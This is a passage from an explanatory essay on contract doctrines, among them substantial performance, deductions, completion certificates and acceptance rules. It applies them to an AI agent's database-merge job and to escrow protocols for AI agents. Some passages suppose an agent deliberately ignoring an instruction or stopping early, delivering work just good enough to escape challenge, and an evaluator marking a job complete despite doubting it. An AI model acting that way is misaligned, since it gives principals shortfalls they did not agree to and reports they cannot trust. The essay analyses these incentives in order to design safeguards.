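| How much of the expected benefit the company loses | Little, since over 98% of the duplicates are gone | A lot, since nobody can rely on the table |
| How well money can make up for it | Fully, for $400 | Poorly, since money won't bring back the records |
| How much the supplier would forfeit | $10,000 over a $400 defect | $10,000, for work of little value |
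| How likely the supplier is to put it right | Very likely, if it offers to merge the rest | Unlikely without the originals |
| Whether the supplier acted in good faith | Yes, if it ran a reasonable search | Doubtful, if it skipped a backup it had promised |

The factors have no fixed weights and can conflict. A supplier may act in good faith and still ruin a database. Under the New Jersey instruction, jurors should find substantial performance only if the effort was honest and achieved the essential purpose of the contract.

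Two English cases show why that purpose matters. In *Hoenig v. Isaacs* (1952), a decorator furnished a flat for £750, but a bookcase and a wardrobe needed £55 of repairs. The owner refused to pay the remaining £350. The Court of Appeal held that the decorator had substantially performed, so the owner owed £295. In *Bolton v. Mahadeva* (1972), a contractor installed central heating for £560, but the house was too cold and the system gave off fumes. Repairs would have cost £174, according to isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva*, a summary for surveyors. The trial judge deducted that amount, but the Court of Appeal gave the contractor nothing because the system didn't heat the house adequately, which was its main purpose.

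The repairs came to 7% of the price in the first case and 31% in the second, but the percentage alone doesn't decide whether the work must be paid for. In *Smith v. Brady*, an American case from 1858, a builder put up three cottages for $4,900 but set the joists 16 inches apart instead of 12. A referee valued all the defects at $212.57, about 4% of the price, and witnesses said that the cottages were strong enough and that the wider spacing was customary in the neighborhood. New York's highest court still overturned the builder's award. The builder had no certificate from the architects, and he hadn't shown that the departures were accidental.

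The result in *Bolton* is severe, since the owner kept a £560 heating system that he could have made work for £174. England's Law Commission criticized the decision in 1983, arguing that people should pay for a benefit they receive. The contractor could have avoided the loss by making the repairs, but he refused. A database supplier that offers to merge the 40 pairs it missed is therefore in a much stronger position than one that argues they don't matter.

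### Repair cost or lost value

Once a court has found substantial performance, it has to calculate the deduction. Cardozo started with the cost of repair, because the owner needs that money to get what the contract promised. But if repair would cost far more than the benefit justifies, the deduction is the loss in value. He gave the example of a foundation made of New Hampshire granite instead of equally good granite from Vermont. It would not be sensible to take down a building to correct that. In Kent's case there was no loss in value, so the builders got their full $3,483.46.

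Suppose the supplier also stored the customers' phone numbers in the wrong format. By the time anyone notices, the billing, delivery and sales programs all read the numbers in that format, so redoing the work would cost $9,000. The mistake lowers the table's value to the company by only $50. The 40 missed duplicates would cost the company $400 to fix, or $600 in repeated mailings if left uncorrected.

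| Rule | Payment with missed duplicates only | Payment with wrong format only | Payment with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment unless exact | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always deduct repair cost | $9,600 | $1,000 | $600 |
| Always deduct lost value | $9,400 | $9,950 | $9,350 |
| Substantial performance | $9,600 | $9,950 | $9,550 |

The last row uses repair cost for the duplicates and lost value for the format. Goldberg describes how a Wisconsin court combined the two measures in the same way in *Plante v. Jacobs* (1960). The owners could deduct the cost of missing items such as kitchen cabinets and gutters. The builder had also misplaced a wall, which made the living room a foot narrower. Moving the wall would have cost about $4,000, but real estate experts said its position didn't affect the price of the house, so the owners got nothing for it.

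Under the doctrine, the company can deduct the cost of a repair that exceeds the loss from the defect, as long as the cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the loss. If the leftover duplicates would cost the company only $300, it could still deduct the $400 repair. A $9,000 repair for a $50 problem would clearly be grossly out of proportion. The cases give no exact ratio at which the deduction switches from the repair cost to the loss.

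Market value can also fail to reflect what the principal cared about. In *Ruxley v. Forsyth*, a 1995 case in Britain's House of Lords, a man had ordered a swimming pool seven and a half feet deep and got a shallower one. It was safe for diving and did not lower the value of his property. Rebuilding it would have cost £21,560. The Lords rejected both that sum and zero, and restored the trial judge's award of £2,500 for the lost enjoyment of a deeper pool. The judge seems to have more or less made up the figure, but a rough estimate of a real loss is better than awarding nothing.

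The legal scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott think courts should award the cost of repair even when it far exceeds the lost value. They argue that a builder who owes only the lost value has too little reason to take easy precautions, such as reading the stamp on a pipe. Goldberg replies that their rule would make builders spend too much on avoiding trivial faults, and that owners would pay for this through higher prices.

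Who is right depends on whether the court measures the principal's loss correctly. Suppose the supplier would make the format mistake 10% of the time, but could prevent it by spending $20 to reread the instructions. If the mistake costs the company only $50, rereading saves an average of $5 and isn't worth $20, but a supplier facing a $9,000 deduction would do it anyway. If the company has a good reason for wanting the format and the mistake costs it $2,000, rereading saves an average of $200, but a supplier that expects a court to deduct only $50 will skip it. The company can narrow the gap between its loss and the expected deduction by explaining in the contract why the format matters.

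Standard American building contracts use both measures. Builders must correct faulty work at their own expense, which Schwartz and Scott take as evidence that the industry prefers repair cost. Goldberg points to another clause, which applies when the owner chooses to keep the faulty work and reduces the price by whatever amount is "appropriate and equitable". That wording lets a decision-maker consider both the owner's tastes and the builder's conduct.

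### Where the law insists on exactness

The parties can exclude this flexibility by expressly making payment, or some other right, conditional on an exact result. In 1991, the buyer of a flat in Hong Kong was ten minutes late for the 5 p.m. deadline to complete the purchase. The contract stated that time was essential and that a late buyer would lose the deposit, which was 10% of the HK$4.2 million price. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court of appeal, enforced those terms in 1997 because businesses need to be certain of their legal position.

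Principals can't always count on courts to be this strict. Open Casebook reports that many practicing lawyers believe courts must enforce express conditions to the letter, while most academics expect judges to keep applying their own ideas of what is important. Insurance companies have tested this more than anyone by making nearly every policyholder duty a condition of cover, and they win some cases and lose others. A condition with a stated reason is probably safer than a general demand for perfection. For example, the company could write that it will pay nothing for a table containing any record of a customer under 18, because it cannot legally hold such records.

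The law starts with a stricter rule for sales of goods. Under section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, a buyer may reject goods that fail to conform to the contract "in any respect". Lawyers call this the perfect tender rule. A company that orders 50 black barcode scanners and receives 49 black ones and a gray one may send back all 50, keep them all, or return only the gray one. A more lenient rule applies to deliveries in installments.

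The seller has a limited right to cure, which means replacing the faulty goods with correct ones. It can do this until the delivery deadline, and sometimes for a reasonable time afterwards if it had good reason to expect the buyer to accept the first delivery. So the scanner seller could send another black one, and the buyer couldn't use the gray one as an excuse to cancel.

Cardozo's opinion suggests why goods and buildings get different treatment. A seller can take back rejected scanners and resell them, so a strict rule costs the seller little, but a builder who loses the price of a house loses almost everything. By that reasoning, the merged customer table should be treated like the house, even though the company could easily send the file back. Verkerke notes that courts ordinarily apply substantial performance to complex services as well as construction.

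Strictness also lets buyers escape a bad bargain. In *Norrington v. Wright* (1885), a British merchant agreed to sell a Philadelphia firm 5,000 tons of old iron rails, shipping about 1,000 tons a month from February. He shipped 400 tons in February and 885 in March. The price of iron had dropped below the contract price and was still falling, and the buyers canceled the whole order. The US Supreme Court upheld the cancellation. It relied on an English case in which a buyer could refuse rice because it was loaded mostly in February instead of March or April, despite evidence that it was just as good. Lord Cairns admitted that buyers might use such terms to get out of a contract when prices dropped, but he thought merchants were the best judges of which terms they needed.

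### Shortfalls on purpose

Substantial performance protects delegates from principals who look for excuses not to pay, but it can tempt delegates to stop early. Suppose the supplier could save $300 by deliberately using the wrong phone format, and the company could deduct only $50. The supplier would come out $250 ahead. Cardozo's exception for deliberate departures is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the company can prove intent and still owes enough that withholding the money would deter the supplier.

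Let U be the amount the company hasn't yet paid, v the deduction for an innocent defect, S the supplier's saving and w the chance that the company can prove the departure was deliberate. If the supplier forfeits U when the company proves it and loses only v otherwise, cheating doesn't pay when

wU + (1 − w)v > S.

With $1,000 unpaid, this requires w to be above about 26%. With $300 or less unpaid, cheating wouldn't be a losing choice even if proof were certain. The company could therefore hold back part of the price until it has checked the work, as builders' clients often do. isurv's *Holland Hannen & Cubitts v WHTSO* summarizes an English judge's view that under such a contract, the money held back usually depends on complete performance, but the earlier payments don't necessarily. The judge added that "complete" here means substantially complete, so the client can't keep the money over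 a trivial shortfall.

Intent is hard to establish. Four judges in Kent's case saw an oversight by a plumbing subcontractor, while McLaughlin saw neglect so gross that it amounted to intent. If the supplier uses an AI agent, its log may show whether it read the instruction about phone numbers and then ignored it. But the supplier may not have known what the agent was doing, and it isn't obvious whose intention should count. Goldberg suggests avoiding a yes-or-no ruling on intent by reading the standard building contract as allowing larger deductions for worse conduct. An overseer could then deduct more for a careless supplier without having to prove that it cheated.

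The doctrine also leads to arguments about what the work was for. A supplier who erased 38 customers' refusals of advertising could say that the purpose was to remove duplicates and that restoring 38 settings takes a few minutes. The company could answer that it wanted a table it could safely use for advertising. In Queensland, the government and its contractor argued similarly over whether the job was to deliver the written scope or to pay people correctly. If the original instructions included a sentence about purpose, the overseer would have better evidence than each side's memory.

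The overseer also needs a repair quote from someone other than the delegate, an estimate of the loss if the defect stays, and a record of how the defect happened. It helps to collect these before repair becomes expensive. Reading the stamps on Kent's pipe would have taken a few minutes on the day it arrived, and the supplier's phone format would have been easy to change before three other programs depended on it.

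For common defects, the company can agree on deductions in advance, such as $10 for each missed duplicate up to 100 duplicates, and have a person decide the price if there are more. For 40 missed duplicates, this would produce the same $400 deduction without an argument, provided the rate is an honest estimate of the loss, since courts may refuse to enforce a penalty. Agreed deductions would also suit the automatic escrow that Tomašev and colleagues propose for markets of AI agents. An escrow that could only release or withhold the whole payment would pay nothing for work with 40 missed duplicates, just as the King's Bench awarded no wages for the mate who died before the voyage ended. But a program that counts missed duplicates will deduct $400 whether the supplier overlooked them or decided to stop searching, so somebody still has to read the log to find out which happened.

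## Who declares the work complete, and what acceptance ends

A supplier that has merged a company's customer records wants to know when its $10,000 is due and when it stops being responsible for errors. The company wants to start using the merged records without losing the right to complain about errors it finds later. Builders and their clients have the same conflict. Their contracts name a person who declares the work complete and list what changes on that date.

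### From a vague standard to a certificate

The usual American form, the American Institute of Architects' A201 (2017), defines a building as substantially complete once the owner can occupy it or use it as intended. This standard is still vague. A new kitchen with a missing cupboard handle meets it and one without running water doesn't, but people could argue for weeks about a faulty oven. The form therefore has the owner's architect decide.

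| Step | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| List of open items | The contractor lists everything still to finish or correct | Nothing yet. Leaving an item off the list doesn't excuse the contractor from doing it. |
| Inspection | The architect inspects the building | The contractor must fix anything that prevents the intended use and ask for another inspection. |
| Certificate of substantial completion | The architect signs and dates it | The construction period ends and warranties begin. The certificate divides up security, heating, insurance and damage, and sets a deadline for the open items. |
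| Release of money held back | The owner pays | The contractor gets the retained money, less an amount for unfinished or faulty work. |
| Final completion | The architect inspects again and certifies | The balance falls due once the contractor shows that it has paid its own bills. Both sides give up some claims. |

The date on the certificate also starts two longer periods. For a year, the contractor must correct faulty work that the owner reports. After ten years at most, neither side can bring a claim.

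A certificate issued too early hurts the owner, because these periods start running and the contractor is no longer counted as late while the building still has serious faults. The opposite error is to let the defect list grow without end, as an owner who is short of cash can keep adding minor faults. Under the AIA form, only faults that prevent the intended use can delay the certificate, and the rest go on the list. The form also discourages needless reinspection. If the architect has a finished wall opened up without having asked earlier to see inside it, the contractor pays if the work is faulty and can claim compensation if it is sound.

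AI reviewers make endless lists of complaints more likely, because they will look for faults as often as anyone asks. If its errors were independent, even Peng and colleagues' best judge of coding work would wrongly fault about two in three correct jobs with ten requirements. A company that let any complaint block acceptance would then need about three reviews, on average, before correct work passed.

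### How small a defect has to be

English contracts call the corresponding stage practical completion, and most standard forms don't define it. Way (2019) recounts in *Material breach of contract and practical completion* that Viscount Dilhorne said in 1970 that the phrase sounds like "almost finished" but means that the builder has done all the construction work. Taken literally, this would keep owners out of nearly every large building, because there is nearly always a minor defect, such as a scratched door.

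The Court of Appeal returned to the question in 2019 in *Mears v Costplan*. Mears had agreed to lease two blocks of student housing in Plymouth once they were ready. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 56 of the 348 rooms were more than 3% smaller than planned. In a 20-square-meter room, 3% is about the area of a small desk. The contract classed any such shortfall as material, and Mears could cancel the lease if nobody had certified practical completion by a fixed date. The certifying agent planned to issue the certificate just before that date, and Mears asked the court to forbid it. According to Howes Percival, £35 million in rent was at stake.

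Lord Justice Coulson ruled against Mears, holding that the 3% clause determined when there was a breach of contract, but not which breaches prevent completion. That remained a matter of fact and degree (Mayer Brown, 2019). On Mears's reading, a single room that was 4% too small could have ended the lease of the other 347 rooms.

The judgment also gave a general test. According to JD Supra, a defect can prevent practical completion only if it is patent, meaning that a reasonable inspection would reveal it, and more than trifling. CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies meaning of "practical completion"* adds that a significant defect counts even if people can use the building as intended. This is stricter than the American form. A sales team could use a customer table that had lost 38 records of customers refusing advertising, so the table might pass the American test, but the loss is more than trifling.

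The ruling left much to the certifier's judgment. Reed Smith (2019) noted that the court didn't have to decide whether the small rooms were in fact a serious enough breach, and advised parties to write down which shortfalls prevent a certificate. Mears could have asked for a clause that blocked completion if more than, say, ten rooms were too small.

### When payment depends on someone's satisfaction

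Some contracts require payment only if a named person is satisfied with the work. Most American courts ask whether a reasonable person would have been satisfied when outsiders can judge the quality. For matters of personal taste, they ask only whether the refusal was honest.

A dispute over a factory wall shows how courts choose between the two standards. General Motors was extending a Chevrolet plant in Indiana, and its contractor, Baystone, hired Morin to install aluminum walls. The contract gave the owner the final say on "artistic effect" and on the quality of the work. General Motors' representative rejected the siding because it looked striped rather than uniform in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. Baystone had another firm replace it, though there was evidence that the new siding had the same stripes. Baystone refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000.

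A federal appeals court ruled for Morin. Posner (1983), in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.*, explained that judges read reasonableness into such a clause to approximate what the parties would have agreed if they had foreseen the dispute. An iron supplier would never let a steel plant refuse pig iron because its shape was ugly. But someone who orders a portrait wants to like it, and a jury's opinion can't replace the buyer's. The factory wall was more like the iron, because the contract specified unpainted aluminum, which seldom has a uniform finish, and the words about artistic effect came from a general-purpose form.

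Posner also argued that a supplier will charge more if it accepts the risk of an arbitrary refusal, and that General Motors had little reason to pay extra for the right to refuse work that way on a factory. He admitted that this was conjecture, and said that an unreasonable refusal would have been valid if the parties had intended to allow it.

The same reasoning applies to these clauses in other delegated work. An outsider can judge whether a merged customer table is usable, so the company should have to give reasons for refusing it. A logo is more like the portrait. A designer who spends $600 on each logo and expects honest clients to refuse 40% of them has to charge $1,000 for each accepted logo to break even, so paying for each draft may suit both sides better. Honesty is also difficult for an overseer to check, although a client who refuses a logo and then uses it anyway shows that the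 refusal was dishonest.

### What acceptance closes off

Acceptance is unusually final in US government building contracts. The standard clause is *52.246-12 Inspection of Construction* (1996) in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, and its wording was unchanged in the March 2026 edition. Before acceptance, the contractor must correct faulty work at no charge, and an inspector's presence on the site doesn't excuse any defect. After acceptance, the government can object only to latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and anything a warranty covers.

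Cohen Seglias' *Latent Defects* defines a latent defect as one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have found. The government has to prove that an exception applies. If this clause governed the customer table, the company would probably lose any complaint about the 38 refusals, because the agent's completion report mentioned them. It would have a better case over two customers called J. Kim whom the agent had wrongly merged, if checking a random sample was a reasonable inspection. As automatic checks get faster, fewer defects will count as latent, because an inspection that leaves out a one-minute database query is hard to call reasonable.

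The AIA form gives owners more protection. After final payment, the owner keeps any claim that the work doesn't match the contract. A contractor who accepts final payment loses every claim it hasn't already made in writing. But an owner who finds a fault during the first year and doesn't give the contractor a chance to correct it loses the right to demand a correction and to claim under the warranty.

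Under the overhauled FAR Part 46, federal buyers can conditionally accept incomplete or faulty work, which the contractor must then finish or correct by a set date. The buyer should generally withhold at least the estimated cost of finishing or correcting the work, plus the related profit. The Defense Department has used this text since February 2026, according to DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*. The first proposals to make the overhaul permanent, from June 2026, didn't include Part 46 (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026).

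### When nobody answers

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer can accept goods without deciding to, either by failing to reject them after a reasonable chance to inspect or by treating them as its own. After accepting, the buyer can still claim damages for a defect if it tells the seller within a reasonable time, but it can usually return the goods only if the defect substantially reduces their value to it. Software contracts often set a trial period, such as 30 days, and count silence or live use as acceptance.

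These rules protect a supplier when a client uses the work for months without signing anything. But they also let work count as accepted when nobody has checked it. If a company's agents deliver 300 pieces of work a week and its staff can check only 60, the other 240 will count as accepted when the trial period ends. The company should record which results somebody checked, so that nobody later relies on unchecked work as if someone had approved it.

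Payment systems for AI agents also need a rule for what happens when nobody responds. Tomašev and colleagues favor the delegate by counting work as successful unless the principal objects in time. In *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for paying agents through the Ethereum blockchain, Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) favor the client. *AESP* (2026), a protocol that lets people control what their agents spend, refers any action that breaks the owner's policy to a human for approval and treats silence as a refusal.

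| Arrangement | What happens if the overseer says nothing |
|---|---|
| AIA building form | Silence and moving in don't count as accepting faulty work. A contractor still waiting for a payment certificate after seven days may give seven days' notice and stop work. |
| US federal purchasing | The law may treat a late rejection as acceptance in some cases. |
| Sale of goods | The buyer has accepted after a reasonable chance to inspect. |
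| Many software contracts | The client has accepted when the trial period ends. |
| Tomašev and colleagues | The delegate has succeeded when the challenge period ends. |
| Crapis and colleagues | The client can get its money back after the job's expiry date. |
| *AESP* | The agent may not act. By default, the request expires after 30 minutes. |

The best default when a client doesn't respond depends on what the silence probably means and whether wrongly assuming approval or wrongly assuming refusal would be easier to repair. Automatic acceptance is reasonable for a draft report, because the client can still ask for changes. Silence should count as refusal when the request is to delete the only log of a merge, because the deletion can't be undone.

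### Provisional acceptance for AI agents

The company and its supplier could borrow most of the procedure used for buildings. The agent proposes treating the job as complete and lists the open items, such as 96 pairs with two billing addresses, 38 refusals to restore and 31 doubtful merges. The data manager checks the table and signs a provisional acceptance that identifies the exact version, lets the sales team use it and sets a deadline for finishing the listed items. If another firm would charge $700 to finish them, the company holds back at least $700 and pays up to $9,300.

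The company can often undo computer work more easily than building work. But once the sales team has used the new table for a few weeks, restoring the old one would erase all the changes the team has made. The supplier should therefore be able to reverse a single merge from the log, and should test this before the company accepts the table.

A challenge period then gives hidden mistakes time to appear. Suppose the remaining mistakes will cost the company $6,000 unless someone reverses them, and half of those left come to light each month. Keeping the log and the right to a free repair costs $300 a month. The first four months prevent losses of $3,000, $1,500, $750 and $375. The fifth would prevent only about $188, less than the $300 it costs, so the period should last four months. The several dozen wrong merges came to light after two months, so a 30-day period would have ended too early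 to catch them. The company can still pay the supplier most of its money on the first day, since the deadlines for payment and repair don't have to match.

In Tomašev and colleagues' escrow system, the principal verifies the work, then gives the delegate a signed credential recording who completed which task, when and to what specification. A smart contract, a blockchain program that holds and pays out money, then releases the payment. The delegate posts a financial stake before starting, and a principal who wants to challenge the work must post a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

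The bond discourages frivolous challenges, but it may also deter valid challenges over small defects. If the principal would recover V by winning, would forfeit the bond B by losing, and has probability p of winning, a challenge is worthwhile only if pV > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(B + V). With a $500 bond and a $200 defect, the principal needs to be more than 71% sure of winning. It will leave many genuine defects unchallenged, and a delegate that knows this can deliver work just good enough to escape a challenge.

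Crapis and colleagues describe a simpler system without a dispute stage. The client deposits the price, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator chosen at the start either releases the whole payment or returns it. Once the client has deposited the price, only the evaluator can refuse the work, so the client can't change its mind. But the client may name itself as evaluator. It could then take the work, let the job expire without responding, and collect a full refund. The provider should insist on an independent evaluator or withhold part of the work until the client has paid.

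Early users found other gaps. On the standard's discussion forum, *ERC-8183*, one participant described an evaluator that rated its own confidence as "insufficient" but still marked the job complete. It had no way to abstain, and it stood to lose money if it let the job expire. Another evaluator described on the forum consulted three AI models and rejected a job that two of them had approved. The provider would have been paid under a simple majority rule, but this evaluator required stronger agreement. The operators of an early live beta also used the forum to advise users to keep less than $100 in each wallet until outsiders had audited the code.

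*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a market in which a shared escrow deducts the evaluator's fee before paying a successful provider. An evaluator that earned nothing for refusing work would have a reason to approve bad work, so its fee should be the same whatever it decides.

*TessPay* (2026) releases money only when evidence of the agent's actions satisfies conditions the parties set beforehand. The related *TessIndex* (2026) requires several outside verifiers to agree that the evidence satisfies the conditions. These checks can establish that the agent ran the merge, but somebody still has to write a condition for whether the merged records belong together. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) adds an underwriter, who decides whether to cover the client's losses. If the agent won't post the collateral the underwriter requires, a human must accept the full risk for the job to go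 ahead.

Most of these systems pay everything or nothing, but in *Diagon* (2026), a test market for AI agents, the buyer reviews the work and then chooses a price between 50% and 100% of the winning bid. This gives the buyer a reason to find fault, like the client in Tirole's model who pretends an innovation is worthless. *Diagon* therefore counts how often buyers pay less than 95% of the bid for work that passed an objective test.

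A delegate that passes part of a job to another agent should have longer to challenge that agent's work than its own principal has to challenge the delegate's. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, a supplier that does this must verify the other agent's work and answer to the company for it. Suppose the company has 60 days to challenge the supplier's work, but the supplier has only 30 days to challenge the other agent's. If the company finds a mistake in the other agent's part on day 45, the supplier can no longer challenge it and has to pay for the repair itself.
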